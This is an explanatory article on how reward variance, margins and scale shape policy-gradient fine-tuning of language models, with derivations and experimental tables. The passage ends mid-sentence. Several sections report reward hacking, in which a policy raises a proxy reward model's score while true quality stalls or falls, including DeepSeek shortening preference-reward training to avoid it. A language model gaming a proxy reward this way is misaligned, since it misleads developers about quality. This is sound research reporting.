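# How the variance, scale, smoothness and margins of a reward shape what a fine-tuned language model learns

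## How a reward score becomes a change in the model

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a large language model writes answers to prompts, some procedure scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage of training comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. It has two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI preferences between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from a check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution.

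The model learns from differences between scores. If every answer to a prompt receives the same score, the update favours none of them and the model learns nothing from that prompt. What the model learns, and how fast, depends on how the answers rank, but also on how far apart their scores are, in what units, and on which answers they differ. One concern is that a highly confident reward model, meaning one that is nearly certain which of two answers people would prefer, leaves the language model too little gradient to learn from. Checking this requires following a score all the way to the weight update.

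### One training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and, by extension, use the same word for the model being trained. A training step runs as follows.

1. The policy samples one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. The answers to one prompt form a group.
2. A reward model or a rule gives each answer a score, the reward.
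3. The algorithm subtracts a reference value, the baseline, from each reward. The result is the advantage, which is positive for answers that did better than expected and negative for the rest.
4. The optimiser changes the weights so as to raise the log-probability of answers with positive advantage and lower it for answers with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its first reasoning models, describes a training run of 10,400 steps for the R1-Zero model. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, for a total of 512 scored answers. During the run, the model's average accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required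 format.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The reward, however, usually comes only once the answer is complete. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Back to Basics* for treating the entire answer as a single action. Every token in it then gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in an answer that happened to end well.

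### The objective and its gradient

The quantity that training tries to increase is the expected reward less a penalty. In the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use, with slightly different symbols, it reads:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(· | x) ‖ πref(· | x) ) ]

Here θ is the policy's weights, x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer that the policy samples, π(y | x) is the probability of that answer, and r(x, y) is its reward. E denotes an average, taken over prompts and sampled answers for the reward and over prompts for the penalty. The reference model πref is typically a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/πref) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β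 sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model.

Some implementations subtract β·log(π/πref) from each answer's reward, so the penalty enters the advantage, while others add the penalty to the loss as a separate term. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many reasoning runs now omit the penalty. The R1-Zero run kept it with a very small coefficient, β = 0.001.

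For the reward part of the objective, the policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to move the weights:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with A(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, A is the advantage, and b(x) is the baseline. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum over all answers of π(y | x)·r(x, y), and its gradient contains ∇π, which equals π·∇ log π. Substituting this turns a sum that is infeasible to compute into an average that can be estimated from the answers the policy samples. Because probabilities add up to one, the average of ∇ log π over the policy's answers is zero, so subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer from the reward does not change the expected gradient.

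It follows that adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes nothing on average. Only differences between answers to the same prompt count.

### Where the scores come from

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a score, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer i to answer j depends on the difference between their scores alone:

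P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The difference rᵢ − rⱼ is the margin, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 means an even chance that answer i is preferred to answer j, a margin of 1 means about 73%, and a margin of 4 about 98%. Developers usually build the reward model by attaching a small layer that outputs one number to a language model, then training it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which falls as the margin in favour of the chosen answer grows. A confident reward model is one with large margins. In the standard pipeline, the policy then trains on the raw score r, without applying the sigmoid.

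Rule-based rewards do not use a learned scorer. *ExTra* (2026) notes that the reward in RLVR is usually binary, with 1 for a verified answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's researchers chose rules for mathematics, code and logic because they had seen neural reward models lead to reward hacking in large runs. In reward hacking, the score used in training (the proxy reward) goes up while the quality it is supposed to represent (the ground-truth reward) stays flat or falls. For helpfulness, where no rule exists, they trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. They used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement learning stage, because they found that more steps might lead to hacking.

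### Three ways to form the advantage

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for robotics and games. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come. In language-model training, the value network makes a prediction at every token. The advantage measures how far the reward that arrived was above or below the prediction, so it can vary from token to token within one answer.

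REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) needs no value network. It samples several answers to a prompt and gives each one a baseline equal to the mean reward of the others. Because an answer's own reward is not part of its baseline, the gradient estimate stays unbiased, meaning it equals the true gradient on average.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also compares answers within a group. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this division introduces a small bias. A separate section covers the division's effects.

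Suppose a group of four answers earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. PPO would give 0.6 and −0.4 if its value network predicted 0.4 throughout. The signs are the same under all three methods, but the sizes differ. If all four answers failed, RLOO and GRPO would give each one an advantage of zero, while PPO, with the same value predictions, would give each one −0.4 and push its probability down.

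PPO and GRPO also clip their updates. Once the probability of a sampled token has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. The effect of clipping seems to depend on the setting. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues saw the average normalised score drop from 0.82 to −0.39 when they removed it. When Ahmadian and colleagues removed it in RLHF, learning hardly changed, and they report that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a tight clip can cut off the gradient for a significant number of tokens. Clipping has no effect at the first update on a fresh batch, because no probabilities have moved yet. The plain policy-gradient formula is then exact for PPO's objective, given the advantages, and is a reasonable guide for the small steps that follow.

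### A policy with two answers

The simplest example of how rewards and probabilities combine has one prompt and two possible answers. The policy gives answer 1 probability p and answer 0 probability 1 − p, and the answers receive rewards r₁ and r₀. Language models turn raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities through the softmax function. With two answers, the probabilities depend only on z, the logit of answer 1 minus the logit of answer 0, so p = σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same sigmoid, but here it gives the probability that the policy writes an answer rather than the probability that a judge prefers it.

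Leaving the KL penalty aside, the expected reward is p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so the exact gradient is:

dJ/dz = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

The policy-gradient formula gives the same result. Raising z changes log p at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) at the rate −p. Multiplying each rate by the probability and reward of its outcome, then adding, gives p(1 − p)r₁ − (1 − p)p·r₀ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀).

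The standard deviation of the reward, over answers drawn from this policy, is √(p(1 − p)) · |r₁ − r₀|. When r₁ exceeds r₀, the gradient can therefore also be written as:

dJ/dz = √(p(1 − p)) × reward standard deviation

The gradient has two factors, and either can make it small. With p = 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient is 0.25, and a step of size one raises p from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the better answer starts at p = 0.01, the gradient is 0.0099, and the same step raises p to only 0.0101. A smaller margin also reduces the gradient. At p = 0.5 with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the gradient is 0.0025, although the reward model still ranks the answers correctly.

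No formula this simple holds in general for a real model, because it has astronomically many possible answers that all share the same weights, but a similar pattern holds. For pass/fail rewards, *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that the length of the GRPO gradient for a question equals √(p(1 − p)) times the distance between the average of ∇ log π over correct answers and its average over incorrect ones, where p is the chance of a correct answer. In the two-answer case that distance is 1. The first factor is √(p(1 − p)) rather than p(1 − p) because GRPO has already divided by the standard deviation. For arbitrary rewards, *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the gradient that shrinks as the reward's standard deviation shrinks.

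### Reward variance and gradient noise

Reward variance, the square of the reward standard deviation, measures how much the scores differ across answers that the policy would give to one prompt. It equals half the average squared margin between two independently sampled answers. Razin and colleagues, in a footnote to their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, distinguish it from the variance of the gradient estimate, which the reinforcement learning literature discusses more often. That second variance measures how much the computed update would change with a fresh sample of answers, and calling it gradient noise helps avoid confusion. Learning is harder when reward variance is low, because there is little signal to find, and also when gradient noise is high, because the noise hides whatever signal there is.

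The two-answer policy shows that the noise in a gradient estimate can grow while the reward variance stays the same. With p = 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0, and no baseline, the estimate from a single sampled answer is 0.5 if the policy draws answer 1 and 0 if it draws answer 0. These average to the correct gradient of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding 10 to both rewards changes neither the reward variance nor the true gradient, but the estimate becomes either 5.5 or −5, and its standard deviation rises to 5.25. Subtracting the mean reward of 10.5 as a baseline removes the noise, because the estimate is then 0.25 for either answer.

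The noise in the gradient estimate seldom disappears so completely. If the policy draws the better answer with probability p = 0.1 and the baseline is the mean reward, the estimate is 0.81 when the policy draws that answer and 0.01 otherwise. The true gradient is 0.09, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.24. Averaging over 16 answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.06, which is still two-thirds of the true gradient.

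*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves that, for a fixed total number of answers and a given baseline, gradient noise is lowest when each answer is to a different prompt. In measurements on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, sampling eight answers per prompt gave consistently noisier gradients than sampling one. RLOO and GRPO can't sample only one answer per prompt because they need several answers to the same prompt to compute their baselines.

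The two quantities are still related. *MMR1* (2025), which also treats reward variance as a source of learning progress, derives that, with the mean reward as baseline, reward variance is the only property of a prompt that controls the spread of its sampled gradients. This is not exactly true, because the two-answer policy at p = 0.5 has reward variance but no gradient noise. Still, gradient noise tends to increase with reward variance. Doubling every margin doubles both the gradient and the standard deviation of its estimate, so a wider spread of scores does not by itself make the update more reliable.

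### Four properties of the scores

Variance is the reward property that affects the gradient most directly. It depends on both the reward model and the policy, because the policy determines which answers get scored. The same reward model can give one policy's answers widely different scores and another's almost identical ones.

Scale is the size of score differences in absolute units. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the reward gradient by c and the reward variance by c². This adds no information about which answers are better, but it changes the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty.

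Smoothness is how gradually the score changes as answers get better or worse. A pass/fail check has only two values, so a near miss gets the same score as nonsense. A continuous score can differ between the two, unless it saturates, meaning that scores cluster near the end of a bounded range and different answers get almost the same score.

A margin is the difference in reward between two answers, and a larger margin means the reward model is more confident that one is better. A large margin helps only if the policy produces both answers often enough. In the two-answer example, a margin of 10 gives a gradient of 0.01 when the better answer has a probability of one in a thousand, while a margin of 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.025 when the two answers are equally likely.

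## Why the gradient vanishes when scores barely differ

For the two-answer policy, the gradient equals the reward standard deviation times a factor that depends only on the policy. A real language model has too many possible answers for so simple a formula, but a ceiling of the same kind holds. In 2023 Razin and colleagues proved that, for any model that chooses tokens through a softmax and any reward between −1 and 1, the gradient for a single prompt satisfies:

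‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

Here V is the expected reward for the prompt, ‖∇V‖ is the length of its gradient, L is the number of tokens in an answer, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's answers. The constant γ bounds the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Neither L nor γ depends on the reward, so if the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, the gradient must shrink too.

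### A short derivation

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar bound in three steps.

1. Take the mean reward V as the baseline. The gradient is then exactly ∇V = E[ (r − V) · ∇ log π(y | x) ].
2. Cauchy–Schwarz limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of r − V is the reward standard deviation, so ‖∇V‖ is at most STD times the root-mean-square length of ∇ log π.
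3. The vector ∇ log π is a sum of L terms, one per token. Each term is the transposed Jacobian times a difference between two vectors: one with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, and one holding the model's token probabilities. That difference has length at most √2, so each term has length at most √2·γ and the sum at most √2·L·γ.

Together these give:

‖∇V‖ ≤ √2 · L · γ · STD

This bound is tighter than the published one, because a standard deviation of at most 1 never exceeds its own two-thirds power. The original proof separates answers whose reward lies within a distance c of the mean from those further away. The near answers contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of the far answers to STD²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγ·STD²/c². Setting c to STD^(2/3) makes the two limits add up to 6Lγ·STD^(2/3), which is the published bound.

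In the earlier example with two equally likely answers and rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the true gradient is 0.0025. The Cauchy–Schwarz upper bound on the gradient is 0.007, and the published upper bound is 0.18.

The mean reward appears in neither bound. The gradient is zero whether a policy's answers all score 0.1 or all score 0.9, although the policy scoring 0.1 has far more room to improve.

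Both results give only upper bounds on the gradient, so a large spread in reward does not guarantee a large gradient. In the earlier comparison, the margin of 10 on a one-in-a-thousand answer gives a larger standard deviation (0.32) than the margin of 0.1 between equally likely answers (0.05), but a smaller gradient.

### Why PPO and Adam do not rescue these prompts

PPO's clipped objective has the same problem. Its gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the first update on a fresh batch, and Razin and colleagues show that the difference at later updates is at most proportional to how far the policy has moved since the batch was sampled.

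GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge small score differences, but it does not help when successes are very rare. For pass/fail rewards with pass rate p, a factor of √(p(1 − p)) remains after the division. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that, if each token's gradient is bounded, the whole GRPO gradient goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. It rescales the total gradient for a batch, so it cannot boost the prompts whose gradients are small relative to the others. If one prompt contributes 0.25 and another 0.0025, the first still has a hundred times the influence after rescaling. If the scores barely differed for every prompt in a batch, Adam would take larger steps, but the noise in those steps would grow by the same factor. Raising the learning rate fails for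 the same reason.

### Low-spread prompts in a benchmark

Razin and colleagues looked for prompts whose answers get nearly the same reward in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by 2023 standards, with PPO and Adam, and estimated each prompt's reward spread from ten answers. In NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words), many prompts had a spread near zero and a low mean reward. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its answers got the same low reward.

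They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning from the same pretrained models. The average rewards on the training prompts were:

| Dataset | Pretrained | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
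| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Reinforcement learning fell furthest behind supervised fine-tuning on NarrativeQA and ToTTo, and did better than it on three datasets where low-spread, low-reward prompts were less of a problem. Individual prompts follow the same pattern. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB it was 0.72 under both, because most low-spread prompts there already had high rewards and little room to change.

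Insufficient exploration, rather than the size of the true gradient, could explain these correlations. A policy that almost never samples a good answer also gets a poor estimate of its gradient.

### Learning with exact gradients

To separate the two explanations, Razin and colleagues turned to classification, where a model has few possible outputs and they could compute the gradient exactly. They used small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR10) and sentence pairs rated for similarity (STS-B). Each network first learned to spread its probability roughly evenly over several labels per example, five for the images and three for the sentence pairs. Fine-tuning then gave a reward of 1 for one label and −1 for every other. For 10% of the examples, the rewarded label was one the network had not learned to give, so almost all of its probability lay on labels with a reward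 of −1.

Because the gradients were exact, training did not depend on sampling the right label. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on the low-spread examples in a reasonable time, but had no difficulty with the others. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward on both. The result was the same when wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, which gave the low-spread examples a fairly high mean reward from the start. Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made the problem worse.

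Poor exploration therefore cannot be the only cause. However, the experiments only covered cases where the spread was small because the right label was improbable. They did not test a reward that barely distinguishes between labels the network gives equally often.

The two-answer policy shows why supervised training works much better when the better answer is rare. Let p be the probability of the better answer. With rewards of 1 and 0, the reinforcement learning gradient is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. Supervised training raises log p directly, so its gradient is 1 − p, which is close to 1. Its gradient is therefore largest when the policy is least likely to give the better answer, whereas reinforcement learning relies on the policy to produce that answer.

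Reinforcement learning can take much longer than supervised training. With very small steps, and time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units by reinforcement learning and 5.6 by supervised training. Starting from p = 0.001, it takes 1,013 and 7.9. For a linear classifier under simplifying assumptions, Razin and colleagues prove that the time until the right label becomes the most likely one grows at least as fast as 1/STD² under reinforcement learning, and no faster than ln(1/STD) under supervised training. Their 2025 paper on reward models, which the next section covers, gives a weaker lower bound on training time for language models in general.

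### Remedies on NarrativeQA

Razin and colleagues tried three standard adjustments to reinforcement learning on NarrativeQA. The default settings gave a training reward of 0.101, slightly below the pretrained model's.

- Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times the default gave rewards between 0.012 and 0.053.
- Higher sampling temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more likely, gave between 0.044 and 0.077.
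- An entropy bonus, which adds reward for a less predictable policy, gave between 0.011 and 0.080.

Raising the temperature or entropy can make the gradient non-zero, but a language model has so many possible outputs that the extra randomness mostly produces more bad answers.

Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537, but most of that gain came from the supervised stage, which reached 0.493 by itself. The difference between 0.101 and 0.537 is therefore a poor measure of how much the warm-up helped reinforcement learning.

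A smaller warm-up gives better evidence for the theory. After supervised training on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the steps, reinforcement learning ended at 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised stage. The brief warm-up greatly reduced the number of low-spread prompts but left the policy noticeably behind the fully tuned one, and reinforcement learning then closed almost all of that gap. The theory predicts this result if the policy needs only enough supervised training to produce some good answers, which reinforcement learning can then make more common.

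### Tests on newer models

The 2023 experiments used no reward model trained on human feedback and no model near today's sizes. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests the remedies on larger models, without isolating the effect of reward spread on the gradient. *CurES* (2025) comes closer. Its methods concentrate samples on moderately difficult prompts, and on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B they kept gradient norms substantially higher than the baselines did. But the norm of a sampled gradient includes noise, so a larger norm does not prove that the policy received more signal.

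*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct modern counterpart to the NarrativeQA tests, using mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually obtained some reward on about 6% of them. An entropy bonus did no better and made the model's output increasingly random. Looser clipping, meant to let rare successes count for more, also raised entropy without making noticeably more problems solvable.

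Qu and colleagues also tried mixing in easier problems, hoping that skills would carry over to the hard ones. Progress on the hard problems levelled off sooner and lower than when the model trained on them alone. They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of a policy to keep improving where it already earns reward while its progress elsewhere stalls. Hard problems contribute only a small share of the batch gradient, and updates for the easy problems can also slow learning on them.

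Results for supervised warm-up on recent models are mixed. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on tasks requiring several rounds of tool calls. The reward rose steadily after warm-up, but without it the reward collapsed to near zero and stayed there. In *ReToolSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 to write database queries. Adding supervised training before reinforcement learning raised accuracy only slightly, from 73.66% to 74.32%. For search agents, *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports similar final accuracy with and without warm-up, although runs without it occasionally collapsed into garbled output.

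These results fit the theory reasonably well. Warm-up helps most when the policy almost never succeeds, and helps less when reinforcement learning already finds successes.

More supervised training does not always help. *SPEAR* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the MATH dataset and got the best result by using 30% of the data for supervised training and the rest for reinforcement learning. Results declined beyond 30%, perhaps partly because fewer prompts were left for reinforcement learning. The kind of demonstration also matters. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on human-written solutions to their hard problems, long training made it memorise the solutions and left too little variety for reinforcement learning. When they stopped early, the model could not reliably write in either its own style or that of the solutions.

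Two other methods create a spread of rewards without imitation. Qu and colleagues put the opening of a human solution into the prompt and let the model finish it, which produced some successes to learn from. The model then became better at the same problems without the hint, and solved about 10% more of a hard training set when allowed 16 attempts at each problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) instead gives Qwen3-4B-Instruct credit for each test its program passes, then switches to all-or-nothing scoring after 100 steps. Where successes were rare but possible, the model then improved faster and more steadily than with all-or-nothing scoring from the start.

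### Measuring the spread for one prompt

Someone setting up a run can measure reward spread before any training:

1. Sample n answers to the prompt from the current policy, with the temperature and length limit that training will use.
2. Score them with the training reward.
3. Compute the mean score r̄ and the variance s² = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² / (n − 1). The square root s estimates the reward standard deviation.

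Dividing by n − 1 makes the variance estimate unbiased, whereas dividing by n would make it too small on average, by 25% with four answers and 6% with 16. Qu and colleagues point out that the length limit can make a solvable problem look unsolvable by cutting off long attempts. The measurement also goes out of date as the policy changes.

With pass/fail rewards, the main danger is that every sampled answer gets the same score even though the policy produces both passes and failures. Mahrooghi and colleagues give the probability of this as pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that an answer passes and n is the number of answers sampled. The table shows this probability for n = 10, as in the GRUE experiments, n = 16, which Mahrooghi and colleagues used, and n = 128, which Qu and colleagues used to select hard problems.

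| True pass rate | All 10 agree | All 16 agree | All 128 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 10% | 35% | 19% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 60% | 44% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 88% |

Sixteen failures in a row are weak evidence of a vanishing gradient. At 95% confidence, they are compatible with a pass rate of up to 17% and a reward standard deviation of up to 0.38, out of a possible 0.5. After 128 failures, these upper limits fall to 2.3% and 0.15. At a pass rate of 1%, it takes about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

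The spread of graded scores is easier to measure if the scores are roughly bell-shaped. The standard error of the sample standard deviation s is then about s/√(2(n − 1)) for n answers, which is 24% of s with ten answers, 18% with 16 and 6% with 128. This formula is unreliable when a rare answer has a very high score, because a small sample will usually miss that answer.

Estimating the average reward variance across a dataset takes fewer answers per prompt than estimating the variance for a single prompt. Because reward variance is half the average squared margin between two answers, two answers to each of several thousand prompts give a good estimate of the dataset average. For single prompts with few answers, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (*Shrinking the Variance*, 2025) move each prompt's estimated mean reward towards the average over the other prompts, which makes the estimates more accurate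 overall. They use this to improve baselines, but with pass/fail rewards it could also improve variance estimates, because it gives a more accurate estimate of the pass rate, which determines the variance.

The standard deviation of all scores in a batch is a poor substitute for the standard deviation within each prompt. If a policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the standard deviation within each prompt is zero. A drop in the batch figure can also be a sign of success. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that it fell from about 1.8 to 0.6 as small models learned to solve GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

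A low spread therefore has to be read together with the mean. For rewards between 0 and 1 with true mean r̄, *SCOPE* (2026) uses the Bhatia–Davis inequality to bound the variance by r̄(1 − r̄). At a mean of 0.02 or 0.98, the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.14. When the mean is 0.98, the policy has little left to learn from the prompt, at least as measured by the reward in use. Razin and colleagues left out prompts with means above 0.9 when comparing the spread across datasets. At a mean of 0.02, the policy still has almost everything to learn, but it needs help to find better answers.

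Pass/fail rewards always have the largest variance their mean allows (the Bhatia–Davis limit), so their spread is low only when the mean is near 0 or 1. Graded scores can also cluster around a middle value. If a prompt's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02, either the policy's answers are about equally good or the reward gives similar scores to answers of different quality. Reading a few of the answers will usually show which. If their quality clearly differs, the problem is the reward, and more supervised training of the policy would not fix it.

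## Choosing a reward model by accuracy and by spread

Developers choosing a new reward model usually compare candidates by ranking accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer preferred by people or a trusted judge. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench report it.

Accuracy does not measure the size of the margin between two answers' scores. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. Both rank every pair the same way, so they have equal accuracy. But if the policy writes the three answers equally often, the first model's reward variance is 160,000 times the second's.

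The ranking is enough for some purposes, such as best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, with no training involved. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model does better at this than a perfectly accurate one. A policy gradient, however, also depends on how far apart the scores are.

### Three theorems about training time

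In their 2025 paper on reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues ask how long training takes to raise the average reward for a prompt by a chosen amount γ. Their theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so they don't account for sampling noise.

The most general theorem holds for any language model that chooses tokens through a softmax, with or without a KL penalty. It gives a minimum training time:

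t ≥ C · v^(−1/3)

Here v is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on γ, the KL coefficient, the answer length and the network's Jacobian. The same minimum applies to the proxy reward and to the ground-truth reward. The gradient bound in the previous section is not enough to prove this minimum, because a gradient that starts small could grow quickly. The proof rules out rapid growth by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the variance. However, C contains the largest Jacobian that the network reaches during training, so the bound would weaken if the Jacobian grew a lot.

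This bound is mild, since cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum time only tenfold. For a tabular policy, in which every answer has an independent logit, the proofs give a stronger bound proportional to v^(−1/2). The two-answer policy follows exactly this rate. Dividing its margin by 10 divides the variance by 100 and the gradient by 10, so training takes ten times as long.

The other two theorems hold only for tabular policies, and their guarantees of fast learning also require a small KL coefficient. One of them states that a perfectly accurate reward model can teach arbitrarily slowly while a very inaccurate one teaches fast. The proof constructs both:

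- The accurate model ranks all answers correctly but fits their scores between 0 and 1/T. Training time grows at least in proportion to T, which can be as large as one likes.
- The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to one good answer and low scores to all the others, which it ranks backwards. The policy moves straight to the good answer, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that answer's initial probability. With 1,000 possible answers, this model ranks no more than 0.2% of pairs correctly.

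The full version of the theorem shows that at almost any level of accuracy, a language model learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others, so the result does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

The last theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. For example, if A and B are both good answers, one reward model might give 1 to A and −1 to everything else, while a second gives 1 to B and −1 to everything else. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The result is reversed for a policy that often writes B and almost never writes A. Both policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so initial quality does not explain the difference.

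### Six reward models for one policy

Razin and colleagues tested these results on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. Because human judgments are expensive, they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth. They relabelled the preferences in UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with ranked answers, to agree with ArmoRM. They then trained reward models on about 33,000 prompts and the policy on another 8,300.

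Five of the reward models differed only in the answers they were trained on. For 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of their training prompts, they had on-policy pairs, which are answers that the policy itself wrote. For the rest, they had off-policy pairs, which are answers from elsewhere, in this case UltraFeedback.

The researchers made the sixth reward model themselves by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which keeps every ranking correct but shrinks the margins on those prompts almost to zero.

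To put all the models on one scale, they scored ten Pythia answers to each of 500 prompts. They then subtracted each model's mean over all 5,000 scores and divided by its standard deviation. The results were:

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
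| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After this normalisation, each model's 5,000 scores have a total variance of 1, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM that share is about a quarter, and the rest comes from differences between prompts, from which the policy learns nothing. For the compressed model, nearly all of the 0.111 comes from the half of the prompts that the researchers did not change.

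Which of the five trained reward models is most accurate depends on whether accuracy is measured on-policy or off-policy. A developer who relied on off-policy accuracy would choose the model trained with no on-policy pairs, which has the lowest reward variance of the five and the lowest accuracy on the answers it would have to score. In these experiments, reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy worked poorly for fine-tuning and tended to cause reward hacking.

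The policy was then trained with RLOO on two answers per prompt, three times for each reward model. Training on the compressed model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, however, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall as reward hacking set in. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given ground-truth reward with a smaller KL divergence from the initial policy.

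### How well variance predicts the result

After one epoch, which in this software covers half of the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.834 with the gain in ground-truth reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured over on-policy and off-policy pairs, had the highest correlation with the ground-truth gain, at 0.940.

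These figures rest on six reward models. If the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 would run from 0.07 to 0.98. Razin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B, and the link between variance and ground-truth gain was much weaker:

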